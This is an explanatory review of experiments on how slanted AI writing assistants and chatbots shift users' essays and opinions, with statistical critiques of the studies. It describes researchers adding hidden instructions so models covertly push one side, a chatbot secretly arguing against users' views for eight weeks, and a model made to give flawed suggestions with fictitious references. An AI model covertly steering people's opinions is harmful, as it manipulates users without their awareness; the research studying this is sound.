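Any single percentage also has a problem, however carefully someone calculates it. *From Formulation to Articulation*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, points out that contributions can depend on one another. A mathematician might reduce a problem to a simpler one, an AI might prove a lemma about the simpler problem, and the mathematician might use the lemma to finish the proof. The proof needed both of them, so a 60–40 split would mean little unless it referred to something specific, such as time or amount of text. The paper recommends describing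 what the people and the AI each did.

The score is still a sound measure of how much a given prompt helps a given model predict a given text. A researcher could use it to compare how closely different models follow the same prompts, provided that one evaluator does all the scoring, because scores from different evaluators are not on a common scale. It can also help someone inspect a single text if the score is broken down to show how many nats the prompt explained in each passage. An editor might then find that most of a writer's score of 0.75 came from a list of part numbers, and could ask whether the article needed them.

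## Experiments with opinionated autocomplete

Logs and detectors can help establish who supplied the words and ideas in a text, but showing whether the assistant changed the writer's views takes a randomised experiment. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 1,506 people in the United States, using an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue.

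The researchers were looking for what they call latent persuasion, in which a language model produces one view more often than another. This makes that view easier to write down, and the writer may come to hold it. In ordinary persuasion, someone composes a message to convince an audience, but latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it, because a model can develop a bias that neither its developers nor its users know about.

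### A post about social media

Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society and replied in at least five sentences. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of three groups: 507 people wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it.

When a writer paused, GPT-3 suggested an inline continuation of at least two sentences. She could accept it one word at a time or ask for a different one.

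The researchers slanted the assistant by adding hidden instructions to GPT-3's input. The first, placed before the writer's text, was to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 still continued her argument, so the researchers added a second instruction just before her latest sentence, to write one more sentence supporting the chosen side. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. The figure was 62% when GPT-3 finished a sentence the writer had begun, presumably because her opening words limited how the sentence could end.

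A separate group of 500 people labelled each of the posts' 9,223 sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one person labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

### Posts moved further than opinions

People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Compared with them, Jakesch and colleagues report, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

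"Twice as likely" is a little misleading because the researchers used logistic regression, which compares odds. The odds of a favourable sentence in the control group were 28 to 72, or 0.39. Multiplying by 2.04 gives odds of 0.79, which corresponds to 44% of sentences, not the 57% you would get by multiplying 28% by 2.04. The same calculation raises critical sentences from 38% to about 55%.

The researchers also gave each post an average position from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable). Both assisted groups differed from the control group by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. In a five-sentence post, that is like replacing one and a half neutral sentences with sentences on the assistant's side.

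Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish. But on average, they wrote 63% of their sentences alone, wrote about 25% jointly with GPT-3, and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About a quarter of the participants accepted nothing, while a tenth let GPT-3 write more than three-quarters of the post. People who probably agreed with the assistant's view accepted more of its suggestions.

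The shift was largest, at 0.38, among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains only part of the effect. The conclusion is reasonable, but the exact figures are hard to interpret because people were not randomly assigned to writing times. Accepting a long suggestion saves time, so the fast group would include many people who had accepted a lot of text, whatever their reasons.

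After writing, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant.

The favourable assistant made participants' views more positive by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one made them more negative by 0.19. A random person from the favourable group would have a more positive view than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. The same comparison for their posts gives about 64%.

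The stance of the posts moved more than twice as far as the writers' attitudes, so a reader who judged people's opinions from their posts would have overestimated how much the assistant had changed their minds.

### Few writers noticed the slant

Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant disputed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. Both groups generally considered the assistant knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said that it lacked expertise.

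Participants also rarely thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument (about 34% of those who agreed with it and about 20% of those who disagreed). Jakesch and colleagues infer from this that people were often unaware of the influence. They are probably right about the posts, but many of the people who denied any influence could have been correct about their attitudes, because the rise from 35% to 45% could have come from one person in ten changing their answer and the rest keeping theirs.

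### Two further experiments

Several members of the same team published a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and preregistered both, committing to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third saw the assistant's arguments as a static list before writing and had no autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to make the purpose of the study harder to guess.

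In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group on a five-point scale (1 = no, 3 = not sure, 5 = yes). A half-point difference would result if half the people moved one step. The static list had a weaker effect.

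The second experiment corrected a weakness of the 2023 study. Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a position may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. These recollections had also shifted with the treatment, by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants may have remembered their earlier views as closer to their new ones. The groups may also have differed slightly from the start, in which case the assistant's true effect was smaller than the survey suggested. Groups of 500 typically differ by about 0.06 standard deviations by chance, which could account for some of the effect but probably not for shifts of about 0.2 in both directions.

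Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested that America should make the death penalty illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant shifted their opinions towards the positions it suggested, while the control group's opinions did not change.

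This study provides considerably stronger evidence than the 2023 study. It covers more topics, including some on which people have firmer views than they have about social media, and initial differences between the groups are unlikely to explain its results. But it is not an independent replication, because four of the 2023 study's five authors also worked on it.

Participants probably did not change their answers just to match what they thought the researchers expected. In 2023, only about 14% mentioned that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, and in the new experiments about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. People who had not noticed a slant could hardly have followed it to please the researchers. The researchers told some participants in the second experiment about the slant, and those participants' opinions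 still shifted.

### Warnings before and after

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warnings to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

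The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. If the 1,097 people formed four equal groups (control, assistant alone, early warning and debriefing), a comparison between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for earlier opinions. A warning that halved a shift the size of the one in 2023 would reduce it by only 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the warnings did not remove the effect, but weaker evidence that they did not reduce it.

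Research on chatbots that argue openly has had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on sixty British policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all sixty, though a label had only a small effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories was about equally effective whether or not participants knew in advance that it would try to persuade them.

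Warnings might help less with autocomplete than with a chatbot, possibly because a suggestion that a writer accepts becomes part of her own essay. She can discount an argument that she reads as the chatbot's, but she may stand by a sentence she chose to keep even if she distrusts the assistant that suggested it.

A writer may also too easily forget a general notice shown before she starts writing. Williams-Ceci wondered whether people need a warning next to each biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows where an idea came from.

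The failure of the debriefing also matters for research ethics. Jakesch and colleagues described their study to participants some time afterwards and linked to a balanced account of the arguments about social media. In the experiment and its pilots, 1,469 people read this material, spending a median of 109 seconds on it. The researchers expected the change in opinion to be short-lived anyway. The later result suggests that telling people about the bias might not have reversed that change.

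### Why writing might change a view

The experiments were not designed to find out why opinions moved, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan. There are four main candidates:

- New information: the suggestions contain arguments that the writer had not considered, and she finds them convincing.
- Self-perception: a writer without a firm view infers one from what she has written, much as an observer would.
- Cognitive dissonance: a writer who has argued for something she doubts is uncomfortable with the conflict, and adjusts her view to fit the text.
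- Biased scanning: writing about one side's arguments makes them easier to recall, so they carry more weight when she answers the survey.

The static list is the best test of whether new information explains the change in people's opinions. If the arguments alone had changed their minds, reading them in a list should have worked about as well as seeing them in autocomplete, and it didn't. But people can skim a list, while autocomplete offers one argument at a time, just when the writer is looking for something to say, so she may think about it more carefully. The result therefore shows that how people encounter the arguments matters, but it doesn't show that the arguments themselves have no effect.

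Jakesch and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that information alone explained the assistant's influence. Convincing arguments should change a writer's view gradually, but the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because the assistant could suggest words for the first sentence too. A one-sided opening may show only that the writer had accepted a suggestion, whether or not she agreed with it.

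Information seems to contribute a great deal to a chatbot's influence. The experiments in *Just the Facts* compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy beliefs. Only the version that had to argue without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by nearly 12 points. An autocomplete suggestion of two dozen words has much less room for evidence than a conversation of several hundred, so autocomplete and chatbots may well influence people in different ways.

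Self-perception and dissonance both explain opinion change by what the writer has written, and the large shift in the posts fits either. Self-perception predicts the largest changes in opinion among people who began without much of one, whereas dissonance predicts them among people who wrote against the view they started with. Testing this requires measuring opinions before the task, which the second 2026 experiment did and the 2023 study did not.

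Williams-Ceci describes dissonance as a conscious adjustment, but that version is hard to reconcile with the survey answers, in which most participants called the suggestions balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. People who don't notice that they have argued against their own views have little reason to feel uncomfortable about it.

Biased scanning accounts for more of the results. Knowing that an assistant is biased does not make its arguments harder to recall, so a warning would do little. Biased scanning would also explain a shift among people who read the suggestions but accepted none, and it fits the finding by Bhat and colleagues that writers in the 2023 experiment tended to raise topics they had just seen suggested. Self-perception could also explain some of this, if those writers made the assistant's points in their own words. Nobody has yet run an experiment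 to test the two explanations against each other.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people had deferred to the assistant as they might to a knowledgeable coworker. Participants rated the assistant's expertise highly, which supports this idea, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to follow its suggestions.

### Writers who accepted nothing

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words. Their opinions were also closer to the assistant's than the control group's were. Williams-Ceci concluded that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". This may be true, but the comparison is much weaker evidence than the main one because it isn't randomised.

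Chance decided who had the assistant. It did not decide who would refuse the suggestions. The control group contains people who would have refused them too, but nobody can pick them out, because they never had the choice. The researchers could therefore compare the refusers only with the whole control group. With *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) again standing for the outcomes with and without the assistant, the apparent shift has two parts:

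apparent shift = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | refuser] + (E[*Y*(0) | refuser] − E[*Y*(0)])

The first part is the assistant's effect on people who refuse its suggestions. The second is the difference that would have existed anyway between those people and everyone else. To see how much this difference can matter, suppose 30% of people are refusers, the assistant argues for the high end of a five-point scale, and everyone else would average 3.0 without it.

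| Refusers' average without the assistant | Control group's average | Refusers' average with the assistant | Apparent shift | Real effect on refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.15 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0.35 |

The comparison gives the wrong answer in both rows. In the first, the refusers already favoured testing and had plenty to say, so they ignored the suggestions and learned nothing from them. In the second, the refusers opposed testing and disliked the suggestions, but still moved towards them.

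The second row may be closer to the truth, because people who disagreed with the assistant in 2023 accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true in 2026, the real effect on refusers was larger than it looked. But refusers could also differ in other ways, such as typing speed or confidence. If researchers measured opinions beforehand, they could compare refusers with people in the control group who started with the same opinion. A better test would disable the Tab key for a random subset of people, who would then see suggestions but be unable to accept them.

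### From one session to ordinary use

In all three experiments, the researchers instructed the model to take a side. In 2023 they wanted to learn whether such influence is possible, so they made the bias as strong as they could. An ordinary assistant will usually lean less, and its lean may vary with the topic and with what the writer has already typed. The measured shifts are therefore poor estimates of how much one influences a writer in a single sitting. They are more relevant to cases where a company or government slants an assistant on purpose, which the researchers did with only two short instructions.

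The experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all well behind current models. A newer model might offer more convincing arguments. It might also recognise that a hidden instruction was meant to mislead the user, and refuse to follow it.

The surveys came soon after the writing, and nobody has measured whether the shifts lasted. Evidence from chat suggests that much of the effect would fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points, about 14% of its original size. If the autocomplete effect faded as much, a shift of half a point would shrink to less than a tenth of a point.

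Jakesch and colleagues point out that a single session could also understate the influence of an assistant that someone uses every day. Repeated exposure might renew the shift in opinion before it fades. Other people read what that person writes, and millions of them may be using the same model.

### Suggested wording in a hiring decision

Unlike the experiments described above, which slanted arguments, *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) slanted only the adjectives, to counter a stereotype. In the study, 672 people assessed two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, whose résumés showed equal qualifications. Participants read the résumés, then wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory, using the CoAuthor editor with suggestions from GPT-4o.

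Suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group received neutral phrases such as "organized and responsible", another received phrases about warmth, such as "friendly and approachable", and a third received phrases about competence, such as "confident in financial analysis". The suggestions matched the tone of the sentence, so a participant in the third group who began a criticism might see "takes charge too much". Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but did not have to use them. They accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, and the accepted text made up 39% of the words about her.

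The suggestions clearly changed the descriptions. Their effect on salaries is much less certain. Participants recommended a starting salary for each applicant, with these average results:

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Jennifer's salary | John's salary | Gap | *p*-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 0.002 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 0.025 |
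| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 0.278 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that suggestions about competence eliminated the salary gap, because the gap was statistically significant in the first two groups and not in the third. But a gap that is not significant may still exist, and these tests compare Jennifer with John within each group. Testing whether the suggestions changed the gap requires comparing its size across groups.

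The published figures are enough for a rough comparison. Dividing each gap by its *t* statistic gives its standard error, which is $984 / 3.18 = $309 for the neutral group and $356 / 1.09 = $327 for the competence group. The gap fell by $628, and the standard error of that change is:

√(309² + 327²) ≈ $450

The change is only 1.4 times its standard error (*p* ≈ 0.16), so it could easily be chance. Half of it came from John, whose average salary was $314 lower in the competence group than in the neutral group, although his suggestions were the same in both. Jennifer's average salary was $314 higher. The gap was also smaller in the warmth group than in the neutral group, the opposite of what one would expect from a stereotype about women's competence.

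Participants' hiring choices did not change reliably either. In the competence group, 44% of participants chose Jennifer, compared with 41% in the neutral group and 39% in the warmth group. More people trusted her to lead a difficult project after suggestions about competence (98) than after suggestions about warmth (75), but the competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral group.

The better-supported effect was one the researchers did not want. Of about 220 people in each group, 126 in the competence group said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, compared with 149 in the neutral group and 158 in the warmth group. The competence group also rated her as less warm and less friendly. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may penalise a woman for seeming assertive. A simpler explanation is that these participants had written less about her warmth and could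 see their own evaluations on the screen as notes while they rated her.

Those notes make it hard to tell what the experiment adds to the debate about mechanisms, because someone who consults her own notes will be influenced by their wording even if writing them did not change her opinion. Liu and colleagues also checked whether effects were larger among people who had seen, accepted or edited more suggestions, and found no consistent pattern. Under a simple form of self-perception, people who accepted more suggestions should show larger effects, since they had written more in the assistant's terms. But the number of suggestions each person accepted was not randomly assigned, so the lack of a pattern is not strong evidence against self-perception.

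### Eight weeks of covert argument

The autocomplete experiments lasted minutes and required every participant to write about the chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a hidden bias under conditions closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

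Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone to talk about politics.

The shift in the 2023 autocomplete experiment was about six times as large as this one. The two results are compatible, because the covert chatbot could argue its position only when the policy came up. If only one user in ten ever discussed the policy, and the chatbot persuaded those users as effectively as the open conversation did, the average across everyone would be 0.036. Alternatively, the policy may have come up often and the covert arguments may have been weak. The difference matters for a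 writing assistant, because someone might use it specifically to write about a political issue.

Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. The autocomplete experiments don't show that a slanted assistant could do this. It would have to reach people who write about the election, change their votes as well as their survey answers, and have an effect that lasts until polling day. The eight-week study is a reason to expect a small effect across the whole population. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on a voter who writes at length about a candidate with an assistant that repeatedly suggests the same side of the argument.

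## Replay interviews: how suggestions change what writers think about

Experiments with opinionated assistants, which compare groups of people, can show that suggestions changed essays and opinions, but not what a writer was thinking when a suggestion appeared. To learn that, researchers have to ask her for an account, which psychologists call a verbal protocol. She can give it by thinking aloud while she writes, or afterwards, often while watching a replay of the session.

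### Thinking aloud and looking back

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a theory of when such accounts are reliable. People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. How much the report disturbs their thinking depends on what they have to do to produce it:

1. A writer may say words that are already in her mind, such as the sentence she is composing.
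2. She may have to put something into words first, such as a picture of her brother staring at his phone.
3. She may have to select or work out an answer, such as her reason for deleting a phrase.

The third kind of report is the risky one because it makes the writer attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, which can change how she writes. If she never had a reason in mind, she also has to infer one. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people explaining their own behaviour were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it.

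Specific reports are better evidence than general ones. Someone who says only that she broke a problem into parts may be guessing, but she is less likely to be guessing if she names the parts and they fit the other evidence.

Even with careful instructions, thinking aloud can affect how people perform a task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers in their heads. It also made them 7–44% slower, depending on the task.

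The effects on writing seem milder. *Reactivity of concurrent verbal reporting in second language writing* compared silent writers with two groups who thought aloud. Most measures of the essays did not differ, but both think-aloud groups wrote less fluently. The group that also had to justify what they wrote took longer and wrote more slowly.

A writer who reports her thoughts afterwards can write in silence, but she will have forgotten a lot of them. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people said more, and revealed more about the steps that led to a decision, when they spoke while making it than when they spoke afterwards.

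A replay helps people recall much of this. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, students made an average of 17.7 statements while thinking aloud on visual puzzles. When they recalled their thoughts afterwards, they made 4.6 if they saw only their answers and 15.0 if they watched a replay of their own eye movements. Some of the extra statements may have been inventions, because people can also use a replay to work out what they must have been thinking. The instructions probably encouraged this by asking the students to explain why they had looked where they did.

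### Reviewing films with a biased assistant

*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) used both methods. Fourteen students and recent graduates in India each reviewed two films, the first without suggestions and the second with phrases suggested by GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version of the model on positive reviews and another on negative ones.

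In a pilot, writers kept forgetting to speak, and they stopped writing to explain themselves when the researchers reminded them. The researchers therefore asked participants to talk to themselves rather than explain their decisions. Each participant later watched a silent recording of the session and described what they had been thinking.

Writers often rejected a suggestion but kept its subject. One writer disagreed with the suggestion "but the writing is also pretty good" and wrote that "the writing of the film was weird". Another had been about to describe the two main characters in general terms when the assistant suggested that they "were different from each other". The writer then dwelt on their differences in the review. The interviewers prompted this writer's recollection with what the writer had said aloud at the time, which makes it more believable than memory alone, but it is still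 a guess about what the writer would have written without the suggestion.

Writers readily replaced their own wording with a suggested phrase, but the researchers saw nobody abandon an idea they had already formed. Writers were most open to suggestions when they had nothing in mind. An assistant that waits until writers are stuck may therefore influence their ideas more than one that finishes sentences they have already planned.

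Some participants wrongly believed that the software had looked up what people online thought of the film. One of them did not think the film was especially bad at first, but changed their mind after a run of negative suggestions. This person took the suggestions as evidence about the film as well as help with the writing.

All fourteen participants wrote their unassisted review before their assisted one, and the two reviews covered different films, so some of the differences between them could come from practice, fatigue or the films themselves. The observations about particular suggestions don't depend on that comparison.

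### Nineteen writers watch their own sessions

Advait Bhat also led *Reactive Writers*, which relied on replays alone. Nineteen people in the United States and Britain wrote about whether social media is good for society, each with an assistant randomly assigned to be favourable or critical. Each participant then joined a video call of 30 to 45 minutes, in which software replayed the session from its log, showing every suggestion at the moment it had appeared. The interviewer paused the replay at these moments and asked what the participant had been thinking and planning to write.

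Bhat and colleagues used the answers to build a three-stage model of what they call reactive writing, in which people get their ideas by responding to suggestions instead of searching their own memories.

First, the suggestions captured participants' attention. Participants began with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic, but when they paused to think, a suggestion appeared and they read it. One, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant started typing faster to keep the suggestions from appearing. Others found reading a relief because judging a finished sentence took less effort than writing one.

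Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly by asking whether she agrees with it. Participants often set a low standard, and some accepted sentences because they liked the prose or because nothing in them contradicted what they meant to say. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Two came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end.

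Finally, the writer edits the suggestion or adds to it. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, felt it needed support, and added a personal experience. Others shortened the text or replaced a few words but kept its main point. Someone reading the finished essay might think the argument came from the personal experience, when the writer had added the experience to support the assistant's claim.

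Suggestions sometimes influenced writers even after they rejected them. One participant, who disliked a favourable suggestion, said that "it made me want to push back at it", and wrote about the same subject from the opposite side. The suggestion had determined what this writer argued about, even though a survey might show no change in their opinion.

Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. One participant denied being influenced because they had rejected some suggestions, but the ones they kept could still have influenced them.

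### How far to trust the interviews

The replay showed the order of events, so participants did not have to remember which suggestion came before which sentence. Interviewing them straight after they wrote also helped. Their accounts of what they would have written without the suggestions are weaker evidence. In the 2023 autocomplete experiment, people's recollections of their earlier opinions shifted towards the assistant's side, and their recollections of what they had planned to write could shift in the same way. If so, the interviews would understate the assistant's influence.

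Some questions could have pushed the answers the other way. The interviewers told participants that they need not justify their decisions, but the interview guide includes "Why did you accept this suggestion?", which calls for the kind of reason that Ericsson and Simon thought people often have to infer. The guide also has the interviewer ask a participant to compare a sentence with the previous suggestion, point out similarities, and say whether the suggestion inspired it. Someone who sees the two side by side may find a connection that did not exist when she was writing.

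Specific remarks are therefore the most convincing. A participant who said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind without the assistant gave a more useful answer than one who only reported feeling influenced or uninfluenced.

### Following a topic from suggestion to essay

To see whether the pattern held in a larger group, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from the 2023 experiment, which had used the same question and similar assistants. They removed damaged or incomplete records and people with unusual timings, which left 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions. They then traced ideas by topic:

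1. They took 30% of the text from essays and suggestions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo propose up to three topics for each sentence, with a short description of each.
2. Software grouped the several thousand resulting descriptions into 40 clusters. Two researchers merged and split these by hand to make 20 topics, such as addiction and distraction, loneliness, privacy, and contact with friends and family.
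3. They divided each assisted essay into bursts of typing and matched each burst with the suggestions that appeared after it.
4. GPT-4o split the bursts into segments and gave each segment one of the 20 topics or none. A sentence about lonely teenagers who also face bullying would become two segments.
5. For each writer and topic, the researchers added up the suggestions she had seen and the words she had written over the whole session, counting accepted words and typed words separately.

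The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. At those odds, a topic that would otherwise appear in 10% of essays would appear in about 31%. Part of this increase is copying, since accepting a suggestion puts its topic in the essay. When the researchers counted only the text that writers typed themselves, the odds ratio fell to 1.65.

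Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the essay, 1.95 of them typed by the writer herself. By this estimate, a woman who saw three suggestions about addiction would write about 13 more words on it than one who saw none, and would type about six of those words herself.

The logs also support what writers said about attention in the interviews. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated from the unassisted writers' pauses that the same software would have shown them suggestions for only 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore paused for nearly 40 seconds longer, presumably to read and judge the suggestions. The exact time saving is a little uncertain because the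 published statistics imply that it was calculated from about 1,515 sessions, more than the original dataset contained.

### Would the topic have come up anyway?

The odds ratio of 1.65 is weaker evidence that suggestions give writers ideas than it seems. Autocomplete also follows what the writer has already typed, so some of the matches would occur without any influence.

An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 writers will discuss addiction whatever the assistant does. Half of them see a suggestion about it, compared with 38% of the other 800, because their opening sentences lead towards the subject.

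| | Typed something about addiction | Typed nothing about addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a suggestion about it | 100 | 302 |
| Saw no such suggestion | 100 | 498 |

The odds ratio is (100 × 498) / (302 × 100) = 1.65, the same as Bhat and colleagues found, even though no suggestion in this example influenced anyone. A modest tendency for the assistant to follow the writer would be enough to produce this result.

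The published models do not adjust for what the writer had already typed. They total suggestions and text over the whole session, so an essay that mentioned addiction in its first sentence and later received a suggestion about it would count as a match. Essay length may also inflate the figure of 1.95 words, because someone who writes a long essay pauses more, sees more suggestions, and writes more words on most topics.

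Random assignment gets around this problem, because chance decided whether a writer received the favourable or the critical assistant. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one to global connections and to friends and family. In the critical group, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the essay text. The difference between the groups is good evidence that a slanted assistant changes which topics end up in an essay.

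Comparing the two assisted groups with each other is safer than comparing either with the people who wrote alone. When Bhat and colleagues cleaned the data, they dropped 9% of the unassisted writers and 17% of the assisted ones, so the assisted and unassisted writers may no longer be alike. But the two assisted groups each lost 85 people. The researchers also labelled the unassisted essays by sentence and the assisted ones by burst, which could slightly change the topic counts.

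But essays include accepted text, and the more interesting claim is about the words people typed themselves. To test it, let *W<sub>k</sub>* be the average share of an essay that consists of the writer's own words about topic *k*. The effect of having the critical assistant instead of the favourable one is:

*W<sub>k</sub>*(critical) − *W<sub>k</sub>*(favourable)

If suggestions influence what people type, this difference should be positive for topics the critical assistant raised more often and negative for topics the favourable one raised more often. Bhat and colleagues plotted these shares but, instead of testing this difference, put all 20 topics from both groups into one regression. They found that topics with more suggestions also had more self-written text (*R*² = 0.51). Some of that correlation would exist even if suggestions had no influence, because friends and family are obvious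 topics for both people and language models to mention when writing about social media.

Even the better test would measure the effect of an assistant's slant, not of any one suggestion. A writer might read a suggestion about loneliness and then write about it. Or she might accept a sentence about bullying, notice that her essay has become critical, and think of loneliness herself as the next point. The assistant influenced her in both cases, but the idea came from a suggestion only in the first.

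An experiment could separate these cases by choosing each suggestion's topic at random, or by showing no suggestion at some randomly chosen pauses. Researchers could then compare what people typed next, because a writer's earlier text would not affect which suggestion she saw.

Counting topics also leaves out which side the writer took. The participant who wrote a rebuttal would count as influenced, just like someone who adopted the assistant's argument. Bhat and colleagues compare this with research finding that news coverage can affect which issues people consider important. A slanted assistant could have that effect even on people it fails to persuade.

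### Asking for a reason in writing

Bhat and colleagues suggest showing inline completions only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting suggestions that would introduce new ideas in a sidebar. They did not test this. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, instead tested making people write down why they were accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

The experiment took place in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes drafting a proposal to test a claim about teaching, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for revising it. Four were sound. The researchers had instructed the model to make the other four flawed, each in a different way:

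- a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- a data source that had nothing to do with the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results
- a structure that was wrong for a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long background section

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions by hand, and 147 were as intended. They randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 to do the same and give a brief written reason.

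| | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time of the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The average student thus accepted 2.6 of the four flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons and 1.6 when they did. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall, so the students had become better at telling good advice from bad. The fall in the number who accepted everything could be chance (*p* = 0.068).

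Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% did, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one at a time.

Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit to having to put a reason into words. They acknowledge that the extra time could explain the result instead, since students who gave reasons took more than twice as long. Being asked for a reason may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. Adding a group that had to write something unrelated to the decision, such as a summary of each suggestion, would help separate these explanations.

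Many of the reasons students gave were superficial. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same comment several times. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it only because it did not suit their argument or topic. Those 18 were right to reject it, but they might have accepted another invented theory that supported their argument.

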